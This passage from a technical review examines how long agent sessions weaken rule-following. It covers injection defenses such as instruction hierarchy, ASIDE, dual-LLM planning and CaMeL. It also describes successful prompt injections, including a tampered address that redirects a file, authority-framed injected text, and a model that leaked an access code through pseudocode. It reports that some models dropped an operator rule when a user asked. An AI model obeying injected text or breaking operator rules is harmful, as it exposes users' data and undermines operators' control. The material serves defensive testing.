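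Other tests found almost no forgetting. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules, then added 400–800 words of irrelevant text in every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after about 140 turns, and the DeepSeek model after 200. But the models kept writing summaries of the session, and GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word, so a recent copy was usually near the end of the context. The test also measured recall more than rule-following.

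In EshAlora's test, 11 of the 19 models wrote the required line in all 30 replies. The line was easy to copy because it appeared at the end of each earlier reply. In eight of the turns, the user tried to get the model to drop it. At turn 28, the user stepped out of the story and asked for the line to stop, although the first message had ruled out any such exception. Four models agreed, including Claude Opus 5, which replied that the user had the right to change the instruction. These models gave priority to the later request rather than forgetting the rule. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 omitted the line on a turn without such pressure. One run per model is too few to rank them, but the results are a reason to record why each violation happened as well as how many there were.

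### An experiment with prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured compliance in a simulated agent session. The experiment covers 12 models and 4,416 trials, and each session follows the same script:

1. The user asks the agent to investigate a connection timeout in a web application. The agent can read files, run commands and search logs.
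2. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight formatting rules in it.
3. The user asks for specific checks, and then keeps telling the agent to continue.
4. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checks that response against all eight rules.

Gamage ran three versions of the script. One had no additional tools, and another added 20 schemas for cloud tools (about 10,000 tokens). The third added 20 neutral schemas of similar length, but Gamage tested it on only two models. Most combinations of model, script version and depth had 30 trials. The table shows compliance without added schemas for two of the four models that have separate records for each rule.

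| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident ID | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
| No markdown headers | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
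| No first person | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| No "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points had fallen to 33% by turn 16, while the incident ID appeared in every summary at every depth. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and warns that a monitor checking only for required text would miss the violations.

The other models varied widely. Gemma 4 31B kept every rule at every depth without added schemas and broke a rule only twice with them. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 77% to 43%, then rose to 63%. For the remaining eight models, the study reports only the share of runs that broke at least one rule. Without added schemas, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini broke a rule in every run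 even at turn 5, so the test could not detect a decline.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Most of the decline is in compliance with one of the five prohibitions. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell in Mistral Large 3, but by less. Compliance with three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above in both models in the table. Qwen 3.5 omitted the audit tag, one of the three requirements, from more than half of its summaries at every depth.

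The final request asked for a technical summary, where bullet points and code blocks are also common. A model may rarely write "however" in such a summary anyway, and the study has no runs without the rules to show how often it would. Compliance may therefore have declined for the rules that go against the model's strongest habits, whether or not they are worded as prohibitions. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal, separate from the step-count study covered earlier, in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a harder task. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of an answer and hardly at all for prohibitions.

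The scoring also treats the two kinds of rule differently, because a model satisfies the ID rule by writing the ID once but breaks a prohibition by slipping anywhere in the response. If a long summary has 30 places where a bullet point could start, and the model has a 95% chance of avoiding one at each, it follows the rule only 21% of the time. Gamage did not adjust for summary length.

The model may also be copying its earlier responses, an effect called self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when models kept running totals. An earlier response that begins with "STATUS:" is an example of following that rule, and one with bullet points is an example of breaking the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and proposes testing it by replaying late turns with a history free of violations, but did not run the test.

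Gamage's paper presents its rules as system-prompt instructions, but the agent received them in a file, and the actual system prompt only described the agent's job. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested the same rule in the same environment and found that Gemma 4 31B broke it in 1.5% of tasks when the user stated it and in 66.0% when it came in a document. All 12 models in that benchmark broke rules from documents more often, though for six of them the difference was about five percentage points or less. In Gamage's experiment, the user told the agent to read and acknowledge the file, which probably gave the rules some of the user's authority and may explain why Gemma 4 31B followed them so well.

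Gamage attributes the increase in violations to attention dilution, but the results don't separate dilution from the effect of the schemas' content. The neutral schemas accounted for 38% of the increase that the cloud schemas caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral schemas were longer, at 620 tokens each against 482, so the schemas' content mattered more than their length in these two models.

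In a regression in the same paper, failure was associated with token count, and turn number had no separate effect. But runs with the cloud schemas always had about 10,000 more tokens, so token count is partly a proxy for the presence of those schemas. The comparison with neutral schemas is better evidence because it changes the content while keeping the volume similar. That comparison does not cover Mistral Large 3, whose compliance on bullet points ended at 20% with or without the cloud schemas.

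In the experiment, some models stopped following some formatting rules within 25 turns and 35,000 tokens of ordinary work, but no trial tested a security rule. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", and expects both to weaken in the same way. However, developers have reason to train models to protect secrets and little reason to train them to avoid bullet points, so the formatting results may not apply to a rule about credentials, which would need its own test.

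### Refusals in long contexts

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this rule need not appear in the context. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether long inputs affect refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents with simulated tools both harmful tasks, such as fraud, and harmless ones. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which include step-by-step instructions, so that the agents' ability would not limit the results. They inserted up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task.

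With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, with most of the loss between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its refusal rate also fell, from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original 80% according to the main text. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks, and GPT-5 kept refusing harmful tasks at a high rate.

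For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding after the task did more harm than the same amount before it, so position must have mattered. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to attend across the gap between the task and the point where they had to act. Agent sessions create a similar gap because tool output accumulates after the instructions. However, the experiment changed the position of a whole task rather than a standing rule.

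The content of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, which a model could mistake for its own.

A refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean that it completed more harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, which may reflect confusion instead of caution, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. In a small share of refusals, the agent had already started the task. A tester should therefore run harmless tasks at the same context lengths and log every tool call that precedes a refusal.

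### A protocol for testing rules

The test should use the agent's real rules, but with harmless substitutes for anything a violation could damage or expose, such as a fake password in a test file instead of real credentials. It should include both prohibitions and requirements. Some restrictions can be written either way, such as "never email anyone outside the company" and "email only company addresses", and testing both versions shows whether the wording matters.

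Each rule should also change what the model does. Canaverde and colleagues kept a rule only if models broke it in at least 70% of responses when they hadn't been given it. Few models would leak a password that often unprompted, so a security test needs a task in which breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish.

Wherever possible, a program should check whether responses and tool calls follow the rules. On ten-rule tasks in Harada and colleagues' test, a program counted 21.3% of responses as following every rule, while GPT-4o as judge counted 65.7%. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges find fewer violations of a rule when they see the whole set of rules than when they see that rule alone. If a rule needs a judge, each call to the judge should cover only that rule.

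Testing at four context depths, such as 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, gives a usable curve of rule-following against context length. The deepest should match the agent's longest real sessions. Every session should end with the same kind of request, one that gives the model a chance to break each rule. Each depth needs separate sessions, because a model tested at 25,000 tokens could copy its earlier response when tested again at 50,000. The tester should also record the number of turns in each session.

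Gamage's 30 trials per combination are enough to detect a large fall in compliance. With 30 trials, a measured 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56–86%, and a measured 20% has one of about 10–37%. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 trials at each depth. These should cover many different tasks, since repeated runs of one task tend to fail in the same way. If a test finds no violations in n trials, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 trials and 1% for 300.

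**Which controls.** The tester can repeat the deepest runs with one change at a time.

| Change to the deepest runs | What a change in compliance would indicate |
|---|---|
| Remove the rule | The rule was affecting behaviour |
| Repeat the rule just before the final request | The model can still obey, but the original copy had lost influence |
| Replace real tool output with neutral text of the same length | The content of the output matters, not only its volume |
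| Correct earlier violations in the history | The model was copying its own mistakes |
| Move the rule between a file, the user's message and the system prompt | The source or position of the rule matters |

After the scored response, the tester can ask the model to state the rule. If the model broke the rule but states it correctly, it could find the rule but did not follow it. If the response gives a reason for the violation, as Claude Opus 5's did, the tester should record that too.

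With 140 trials each, the four depths and five controls come to 1,260 sessions. If the tester saves the histories and runs only the final request, these sessions take about 95 million input tokens. The tester could first run 30 trials each, using about 20 million tokens, to find the rules that deserve the larger test.

Testers should set a minimum compliance rate for each rule before the test begins. Gamage defines a "safe turn depth" as the point where compliance drops below 50%, which gives 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3, with a confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7. A 50% minimum is far too low for a rule that protects anything. With a 90% minimum, Mistral Large 3 would have failed on bullet points by turn 5. A rule against deleting customer data needs a much stricter limit, and even 300 trials without a deletion could not rule out a rate of one deletion per hundred sessions.

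## Trusted instructions and untrusted tool output in one window

Harmless tool output can weaken an agent's rules as it accumulates, at least in some models and for some rules. Hostile tool output can inject an instruction that the model then carries out. Both failures are possible because the model receives the operator's rules and a stranger's web page as one text. The evidence only partly supports the view that injection is an extreme case of weakening and that a shorter context would fix both. Long inputs can undo the training that teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, but a model without such training follows them in short inputs too.

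### How a model distinguishes a rule from a web page

A standard language model has one embedding, or starting vector, for each token in its vocabulary, so the word "delete" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in a stranger's email. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, the model therefore has to infer from context whether to act on a token or only process it. Role markers help, but they are only tokens in the same text. Bousetouane (2026) concludes in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that labels and delimiters reduce the risk of injection but do not form a complete security boundary.

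A model should not ignore every instruction in tool output, because some are legitimate. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks the agent to confirm an action by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that refused to enter the code would fail its task.

The same text can also play different roles depending on the user's task. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, describe an email whose sender asks when a company will release its next model. The question is information to report if the user has asked for a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request if the user has asked the agent to answer them. That request conflicts with the operator's rule against sharing project details with outsiders.

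### From a weakened rule to an obeyed injection

Suppose an operator tells an agent never to send customer records outside the company. After 100,000 tokens of ordinary logs, the agent emails some records to an outside contractor. The rule had lost its influence, even though nobody attacked the agent. In another session, the agent reads a web page where a stranger has written a request for the records, treats that text as an instruction, and sends them.

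An argument that long sessions make injection more likely needs three steps:

1. Harmless tool output reduces the influence of the operator's rule.
2. A rule with less influence loses more often to a conflicting instruction.
3. The injected instruction keeps more of its influence than the rule does, so it wins more often as the session grows.

Earlier sections support the claim that rules lose influence, though unevenly. Attention dilution does not support the claim that injections keep more of their influence, because harmless text takes weight from them too. In the softmax formula, the ratio between the weights of a rule token and an injected token is e^(s_rule − s_injection), where s is each token's score, so it does not depend on the number of other tokens. If both score 8 higher than the filler, each gets about 43% of the weight in a window of 1,000 tokens and 2.8% in a window of 100,000.

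An injected instruction could have more influence than the system prompt because the system prompt stays at the start of the window, while the latest tool output is close to where the model is writing. Training could also contribute if a model learned to ignore injected instructions in short texts and that behavior does not carry over to long ones.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. Developers train a model on conflicts between these levels and reward it for following the higher one. Later teams did this with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. Training makes a model tend to follow the ranking, but nothing in the program enforces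 it.

Without dedicated training, small models can have very little tendency to follow trusted instructions over conflicting tool output. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the tool-use tasks of IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. Without reasoning, the model scored 72% when the instructions agreed and 4% when they conflicted. The score on conflicts rose to 27% with reasoning, 33% with a reminder of which instructions take priority, and 39% with training on conflicts between system and user instructions. That training contained no tool messages, so some of what the model learned carried over to a new source of instructions.

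A model that follows the operator's instructions may be responding to the system role, to their position or to a label naming their source. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects by sending the same instructions in different ways to 14 open-weight models, with reasoning on and off where possible. Each scenario contained incompatible instructions, such as two naming styles for the same data field, and a program checked which one the model followed.

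When the operator's line came first and a later line conflicted with it, every Qwen model usually followed the later line. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the operator's line in only 6% of conflicts. The gpt-oss models followed it in most conflicts when they acted at all. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, the operator's text prevailed 6 to 49 percentage points more often when it was in a labelled user message at the start than when it was in the system role.

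When a tool result conflicted with the user's instruction, Qwen3-14B without reasoning sided with the user only 53% of the time. However, the tool result came from a configuration reader, a source an agent might reasonably obey, and none of the text was an attack. More generally, models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. Builders will therefore rarely be able to tell from a log of an agent's replies that it had to choose between two instructions.

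### Conflicts after a long conversation

Most instruction-hierarchy tests are short. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) limits its tests to bounded conflicts because a lower score in a longer session could reflect a harder task, a longer context or accumulated state instead of a weaker hierarchy.

Kariyappa and Suh placed a system rule at the start of a conversation and a conflicting user request at the end, with 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges in between. At each length, they tested the same 541 conflicts over formatting and wording and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally broke the system rule more often as the number of exchanges grew, especially in conflicts over formatting and wording.

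They also used the models' written reasoning to find the stage at which each violation began:

- **Identification:** the reasoning leaves out or misstates the relevant rule.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning mentions the rule but ranks the instructions wrongly.
- **Realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the response breaks the rule anyway.

In conflicts over formatting and wording, Qwen3.6 mostly failed at resolution when nothing separated the two instructions. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the rule at all, which fits the idea that harmless text weakens a rule. In safety conflicts, by contrast, Gemma stayed highly compliant at every length, while Qwen3.6 kept identifying the rule but ranking it wrongly. In one realization failure, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then translated its instructions into pseudocode that contained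 the code.

In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the last message asked for French. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7% after one harmless exchange to zero after eight. Yet when asked whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, the model almost always answered correctly. It could still read the rule at that distance, but did not apply it unprompted.

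With two reservations, these results support the claim that a model is more likely to follow a later instruction over a conflicting rule when the rule is far back in the context. The assistant did what the user asked in every inserted exchange, so the model may have been copying that pattern. The conflicting instruction also came from the user, who has real authority, and a model trained to distrust tool output may ignore the same instruction in a web page.

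### Attention during an injection

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of what happens inside a model during a prompt injection. It gave small open models an instruction and some data, with or without an injected instruction in the data, and measured how much attention each head put on the original instruction just before the model wrote its first token. In certain heads, that attention was high for clean data but shifted sharply to the injected text when the data contained an injection. Attacks that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

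The researchers turned this into a detector. It averages attention to the instruction across the heads where clean and attacked inputs differed most, and flags an input if the average is low. In Llama 3 8B, using about 0.3% of the heads worked best. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was at least 0.97 for all five models on two sets of short texts.

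Hung and colleagues also tested whether longer data alone lowers the score. Attention to the instruction fell only slightly as harmless data grew, far less than proportionally. The selected heads evidently gave the instruction a large enough score advantage to withstand dilution at these short lengths. An injected sentence had a much larger effect than added length in this experiment. The study did not test whether changing attention directly changes the model's behavior, so the shift in attention may accompany obedience to the injected sentence without causing it.

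The pattern holds less reliably in agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the detector on 51 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the tool outputs of simulated agents. Average AUROC was 0.57, close to chance, compared with 0.97 on short single-turn texts. With long, structured tool output, the scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads put relatively more attention on the user's instruction when an injection was present, the opposite of the shift the detector relies on.

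Some signal remained in other heads. A classifier that weighs every head separately reached 0.94 when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo, but at most 0.65 when they trained it on other data. The AgentDojo inputs differed from the short texts in structure as well as length, so the results do not show whether structure or length made the original detector fail. To use such a detector, a builder needs examples from the agent's own environment and access to the model's internals.

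### The position of an injection in a run

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an injected instruction in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. There were 20 tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarizing a file, and one run per task at each position. An attack counted as successful only if the agent passed the attacker's target to a tool that takes an action. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

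| Position of the injection | Successful attacks | Runs that ended before reaching it | Successes among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 4 of 20 (20%) | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the fall from 60% to zero occurred because the agent finished early, rather than because the model became more resistant during the run. No task needed more than three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth position only if it made extra calls.

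The values in the last column also fall, but the counts are small. Chance could explain the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7, and the runs that continued were on different tasks from those that stopped. Rashidi inferred from the number of calls whether an agent had reached the injection, but in one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called that tool first.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an injected instruction. In 9 of its 20 runs with the injection in the first position, it called no tools, so it never saw the injection. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not take the attacker's action. Those 11 runs are good evidence of some resistance, but weaker evidence than 20 refusals in 20 runs would be.

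Rashidi notes that cleaning only the first tool output would have prevented two-thirds of the successful attacks. That figure depends on how short the tasks were. In a session with 25 calls, the first output is 4% of what the agent reads, and an attacker who knew about the defense would target later outputs. The wording of the injection may matter too. At the first call, the original phrasing succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and three alternatives in 5, 11 and 15, but none differed significantly from the original.

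This study does not test whether a longer context makes an agent easier to mislead, because its contexts were short and the injection's position changed along with the agent's chance of reaching it.

### Tests that change the amount of harmless text

The closest available test uses documents. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked models to review papers, screen résumés, check code and summarize emails, with an injected instruction hidden in the text. To isolate the effect of length, they used the same paper, injection and model (Llama 3.1 8B) and varied how much of the paper the model received.

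| Text the model received | No defense | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Each percentage is the share of attacks that succeeded. PromptLocate is a tool that finds and removes injected passages. Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model trained to ignore instructions in data. The last row is identical to the paper's average over all four kinds of document, so it may not be specific to papers. A separate table for full papers gives 100% with no defense, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with SecAlign, so the increase is at least as large with those figures.

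Length made a large difference only where a defense had worked on the short text. The undefended model already followed the injection 92% of the time when it read just an abstract, so a longer text could not raise the rate much. Reminders in the prompt, delimiters around the document and a repeat of the task after it left the injection's success rate at 90% or more at every length. With SecAlign, the model resisted every injection at the shortest length but followed most of them at the longest.

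The experiment does not identify the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest dilution and the relative positions of the two instructions as possible causes. SecAlign may also have been trained mostly on short texts, which would make full papers unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues tested only the 8-billion-parameter version, and a larger one may do better.

Recent models are also vulnerable on full-length documents. The strongest hand-written attack, which presents the injected text as coming from someone in authority, succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases, averaged over the four tasks. Without an injection, GPT-5.6 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 8% of cases.

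All of these tests put one document into a single call, whereas an agent accumulates text over many calls. *Divide and Inject* (2026) varies harmless filler from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens in agents that use tools, but it also adapts the attack to each case, so its results don't separate the effect of length from that of the attacker's effort. No published test appears to hold one injection fixed in an agent session and vary only the amount of harmless tool output.

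A builder could run that test on the 25-call session from the first section, using fake tools, fake data and an existing benchmark injection:

1. Prepare a history of 25 tool calls in which each output has 200, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. This gives 5,000, 25,000 or 100,000 tokens of tool output with the same number of steps.
2. Put the injection in the last output, and run the model only from that point. Every run then meets the text, which avoids the main problem in Rashidi's study.
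3. Repeat with the injection in the first output, so that the harmless text comes after it and both instructions are far from the end.
4. Run the same histories with no injection, to see how often the agent takes the unwanted action anyway and how often it still completes its task.

If a longer context raises the attack success rate only when the injection is in the last output, the injection's closeness to the end is probably responsible. If the rate rises at both positions, total length or unfamiliarity is a better explanation. The tester should also count runs in which the agent neither obeyed the injection nor finished its task, because an agent too confused to do its own task may also fail to carry out the injected one. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs per condition, or 1,800 runs and roughly 100 million input tokens for the whole test.

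### Separate representations for instructions and data

If the trouble starts because a token has the same vector in a rule and in a web page, one remedy is to use a different vector in each. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, does this by rotating the embedding of every data token. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their original vectors. The rotation adds no parameters, and the model can distinguish the two kinds of token starting at its first layer.

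An existing model then needs fine-tuning to make use of the difference. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, without any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and gave a high score to a model that carried it out only in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning with role markers. It also reduced successful injections on four test sets:

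| Test set | Role markers only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45.0% | 36.0% |

Usefulness stayed about the same on most measures. The main drawback is that ASIDE requires modifying and retraining the model, so a builder who rents a closed model without access to its weights can't use it. The program must also label every token as instruction or data before the model reads it. That is easy for an email body, which is always data, but harder for the model's own summary of the email. The tests covered only single exchanges, so it is unclear whether the separation would hold after 100,000 tokens of tool output. Models with ASIDE also still followed 28–36% of the StruQ attacks, so they need other protection.

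### A planner that never reads untrusted text

Another approach changes what the model reads instead of changing the model. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says the purpose is to separate the agent's choice of actions from its processing of untrusted data. Builders also use a separate model for reading to save context, but this protects the privileged model only if the reading model's free text never enters the privileged model's window.

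This pattern still lets an attacker change the data that a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget file to the address that Sam gives in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to open the notes, have the quarantined model extract Sam's address, and send the file there. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step but can replace the address, so the agent follows its plan and sends the file to the attacker.

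CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes this gap by keeping track of where data came from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
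4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

In the budget example, the file's tag lists the colleagues who may read it. The attacker's address is not on the list, so the policy denies the call. The policy is code that runs outside the context window, so the check does not depend on any model noticing the attack, and a longer context does not weaken it.

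According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code.

A benchmark score may not reflect some drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies, and a policy strict enough to stop the attacker may also block a legitimate message to Sam's new address. Planning before reading works well when the steps of a request are clear in advance, but less well for an investigation, where the contents of each log file determine which one to open next.

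CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects answers. In the paper-review task of Liu and colleagues, the attacker wants a high rating, and the quarantined model has to produce that rating from the untrusted text. The interpreter could prevent the reviewer from sending emails, but it could not distinguish a high rating based on the paper's merits from one caused by an injected instruction.

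Defenses that watch for suspicious behavior are easier to add to an existing agent. Kariyappa and Suh tested two ways for the model that writes the response to also check for conflicts. One checks the input while the model generates the main response, and the other checks the finished draft. The input check added 17% to the median response time, and the draft check added 48%. The draft check cut violations of formatting and wording rules by 81–99%. Against attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the better check reduced successes on GPT-5.3 by only 45%.

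Other defenses stop attacks mainly by preventing agents from completing their tasks. MELON runs each step a second time with the user's request hidden and blocks any tool call that appears both times, since the request cannot have caused it. This doubles the computation. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, tested MELON against attacks spread over several steps and found that at most 0.4% succeeded, but the agents completed only 14–27% of their tasks under attack. A builder comparing defenses therefore needs both numbers.

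### What a shorter context can and cannot fix

Deleting old tool output directly counters the weakening of rules. If the program keeps only the latest of the 25 tool outputs, the window in the earlier example shrinks from 112,640 tokens to 16,640, and the system prompt's share rises from 2.7% to 18%. Fewer tokens then compete with the rule for attention, and the rule is closer to the end of the window. A shorter window may also preserve a trained defense, as it did for SecAlign, which resisted every attack when it was given only an abstract.

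But a short window doesn't protect a model that cannot tell data from instructions, because the one tool output left after all the deletions may be the hostile one. Undefended Llama followed 92% of the injections in abstracts, and GPT-4o-mini followed 12 of the 18 that appeared at its first tool call, when its window held the least text.

Deletion also cannot prevent the agent's first response to an injection, because the agent has to read a page before the program can remove it. If 1% of tool outputs contain an injection, an agent that reads 25 outputs has a 22% chance of reading at least one injection, even if it discards each output after use. Deleting outputs quickly limits how many later steps the injected text can influence, but it does not undo an email the agent has already sent, and it fails if the agent has copied the instruction into its own notes.

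## Deciding what to admit, remove and repeat during a run

Before each model call, a builder can decide what to add to the window, what to delete and which rules to restate. The evidence is stronger for keeping bulky tool output out of the window than for cleaning it up later. In coding tasks, deleting old output saves money, usually with little loss of accuracy. Summaries save space, but they can drop a rule or hide where a claim came from. A rule that must never fail belongs in code, because a check outside the window works the same way however long the context gets.

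### A minimal but sufficient starting prompt

In its essay, Anthropic recommends the shortest system prompt that fully describes the desired behaviour, though this may still be long. It suggests starting with a minimal prompt on the best available model, then adding instructions and examples to address the failures that appear. It warns against hard-coding a response to every situation, because such prompts break easily, and against guidance so vague that the model has nothing definite to follow. It also prefers a few varied examples to a long list of edge cases. The essay gives no measurements to support this advice.

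In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a small test to separate a prompt's length from its content. They ran Qwen3-4B with four system prompts on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

| System prompt | Average length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 tokens | 22.9% |
| Default, written out twice | 452 tokens | 23.6% |
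| Stronger, with two added instructions | 302 tokens | 36.0% |
| Stronger, with all four added instructions | 448 tokens | 37.5% |

Duplicating the prompt raised the score by 0.7 points, well within the 3-point variation between runs. The first two instructions added 74 tokens and raised the score by 13 points. They tell the model to stop once it has met the request, to ask for missing details and to check each tool's required fields. The other two instructions added 146 more tokens and raised the score by another 1.5 points, which chance could explain. Adding useful instructions can therefore raise scores, but the gain can level off quickly.

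The stronger prompt also changed the format of tool calls and dropped a ban on any other text, so the added instructions may not account for all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues ran each version once. The prompts were also too short to show whether 220 extra tokens would do harm in a window that already holds 100,000.

Tool schemas take up more of the 25-call session than the system prompt does. Cutting the 20 tools to 10 would save 4,820 tokens, slightly more than one tool output. The stronger reason to keep the list short is that similar tools are easy to confuse. Anthropic names bloated tool sets as one of the most common failures it sees. It suggests checking whether a human engineer can say which of two tools fits a situation, because if the engineer can't, the agent won't do better.

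The same applies to skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. An installed skill keeps its description in the system prompt so that the model can notice when to use it. Yin and colleagues measured 50–280 tokens per description, so 50 installed skills would add 2,500–14,000 tokens to every call. They propose loading most skills only when someone names them, but the model then can't choose those skills on its own. They also argue that an agent can reliably pick from fewer than 100 installed skills, but they work on a product that uses the alternative they propose.

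### Limits on what a tool returns

If the program capped each of the 25 tool outputs at 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the session would end at 37,640 tokens and the system prompt's share would be 8.0%. But the cap could remove the line the agent needs. It is safer to store the full output outside the window and let the agent search it or read it a page at a time.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used such a design in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks across 32 applications. The program cuts each output at 100,000 characters and gives the agent a tool for paging through the rest, 10,000 characters at a time. Depending on the model, about 15–35% of runs included an overlong output, such as the source code of a large web page or a full database listing. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, but a few did about as well as usual.

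This comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks that produce huge outputs may be harder for other reasons. But Li and colleagues report that many of these tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices, and that models got stuck trying to process the text. Their cap of 100,000 characters was also high. At four characters per token, it is about 25,000 tokens, or as much as six of the session's outputs combined.

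The agent can also load material only when it needs it. Anthropic describes agents that keep file paths, saved queries and links in the window instead of the contents. Claude Code reads a project's instruction file at the start, then finds other files by searching, and can read just the first or last lines of a large one. This is slower than loading material in advance, and an agent with poor search tools may fill its window with results from fruitless searches.

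An agent can also use programmatic tool calling, where the model writes a short script that calls the tools. The script processes the intermediate results, and only its final output enters the context window. In one LOCA-bench run, a script went through every page of a shop's catalogue and picked out the products with low stock, whereas an agent calling the same tool directly has to read every page.

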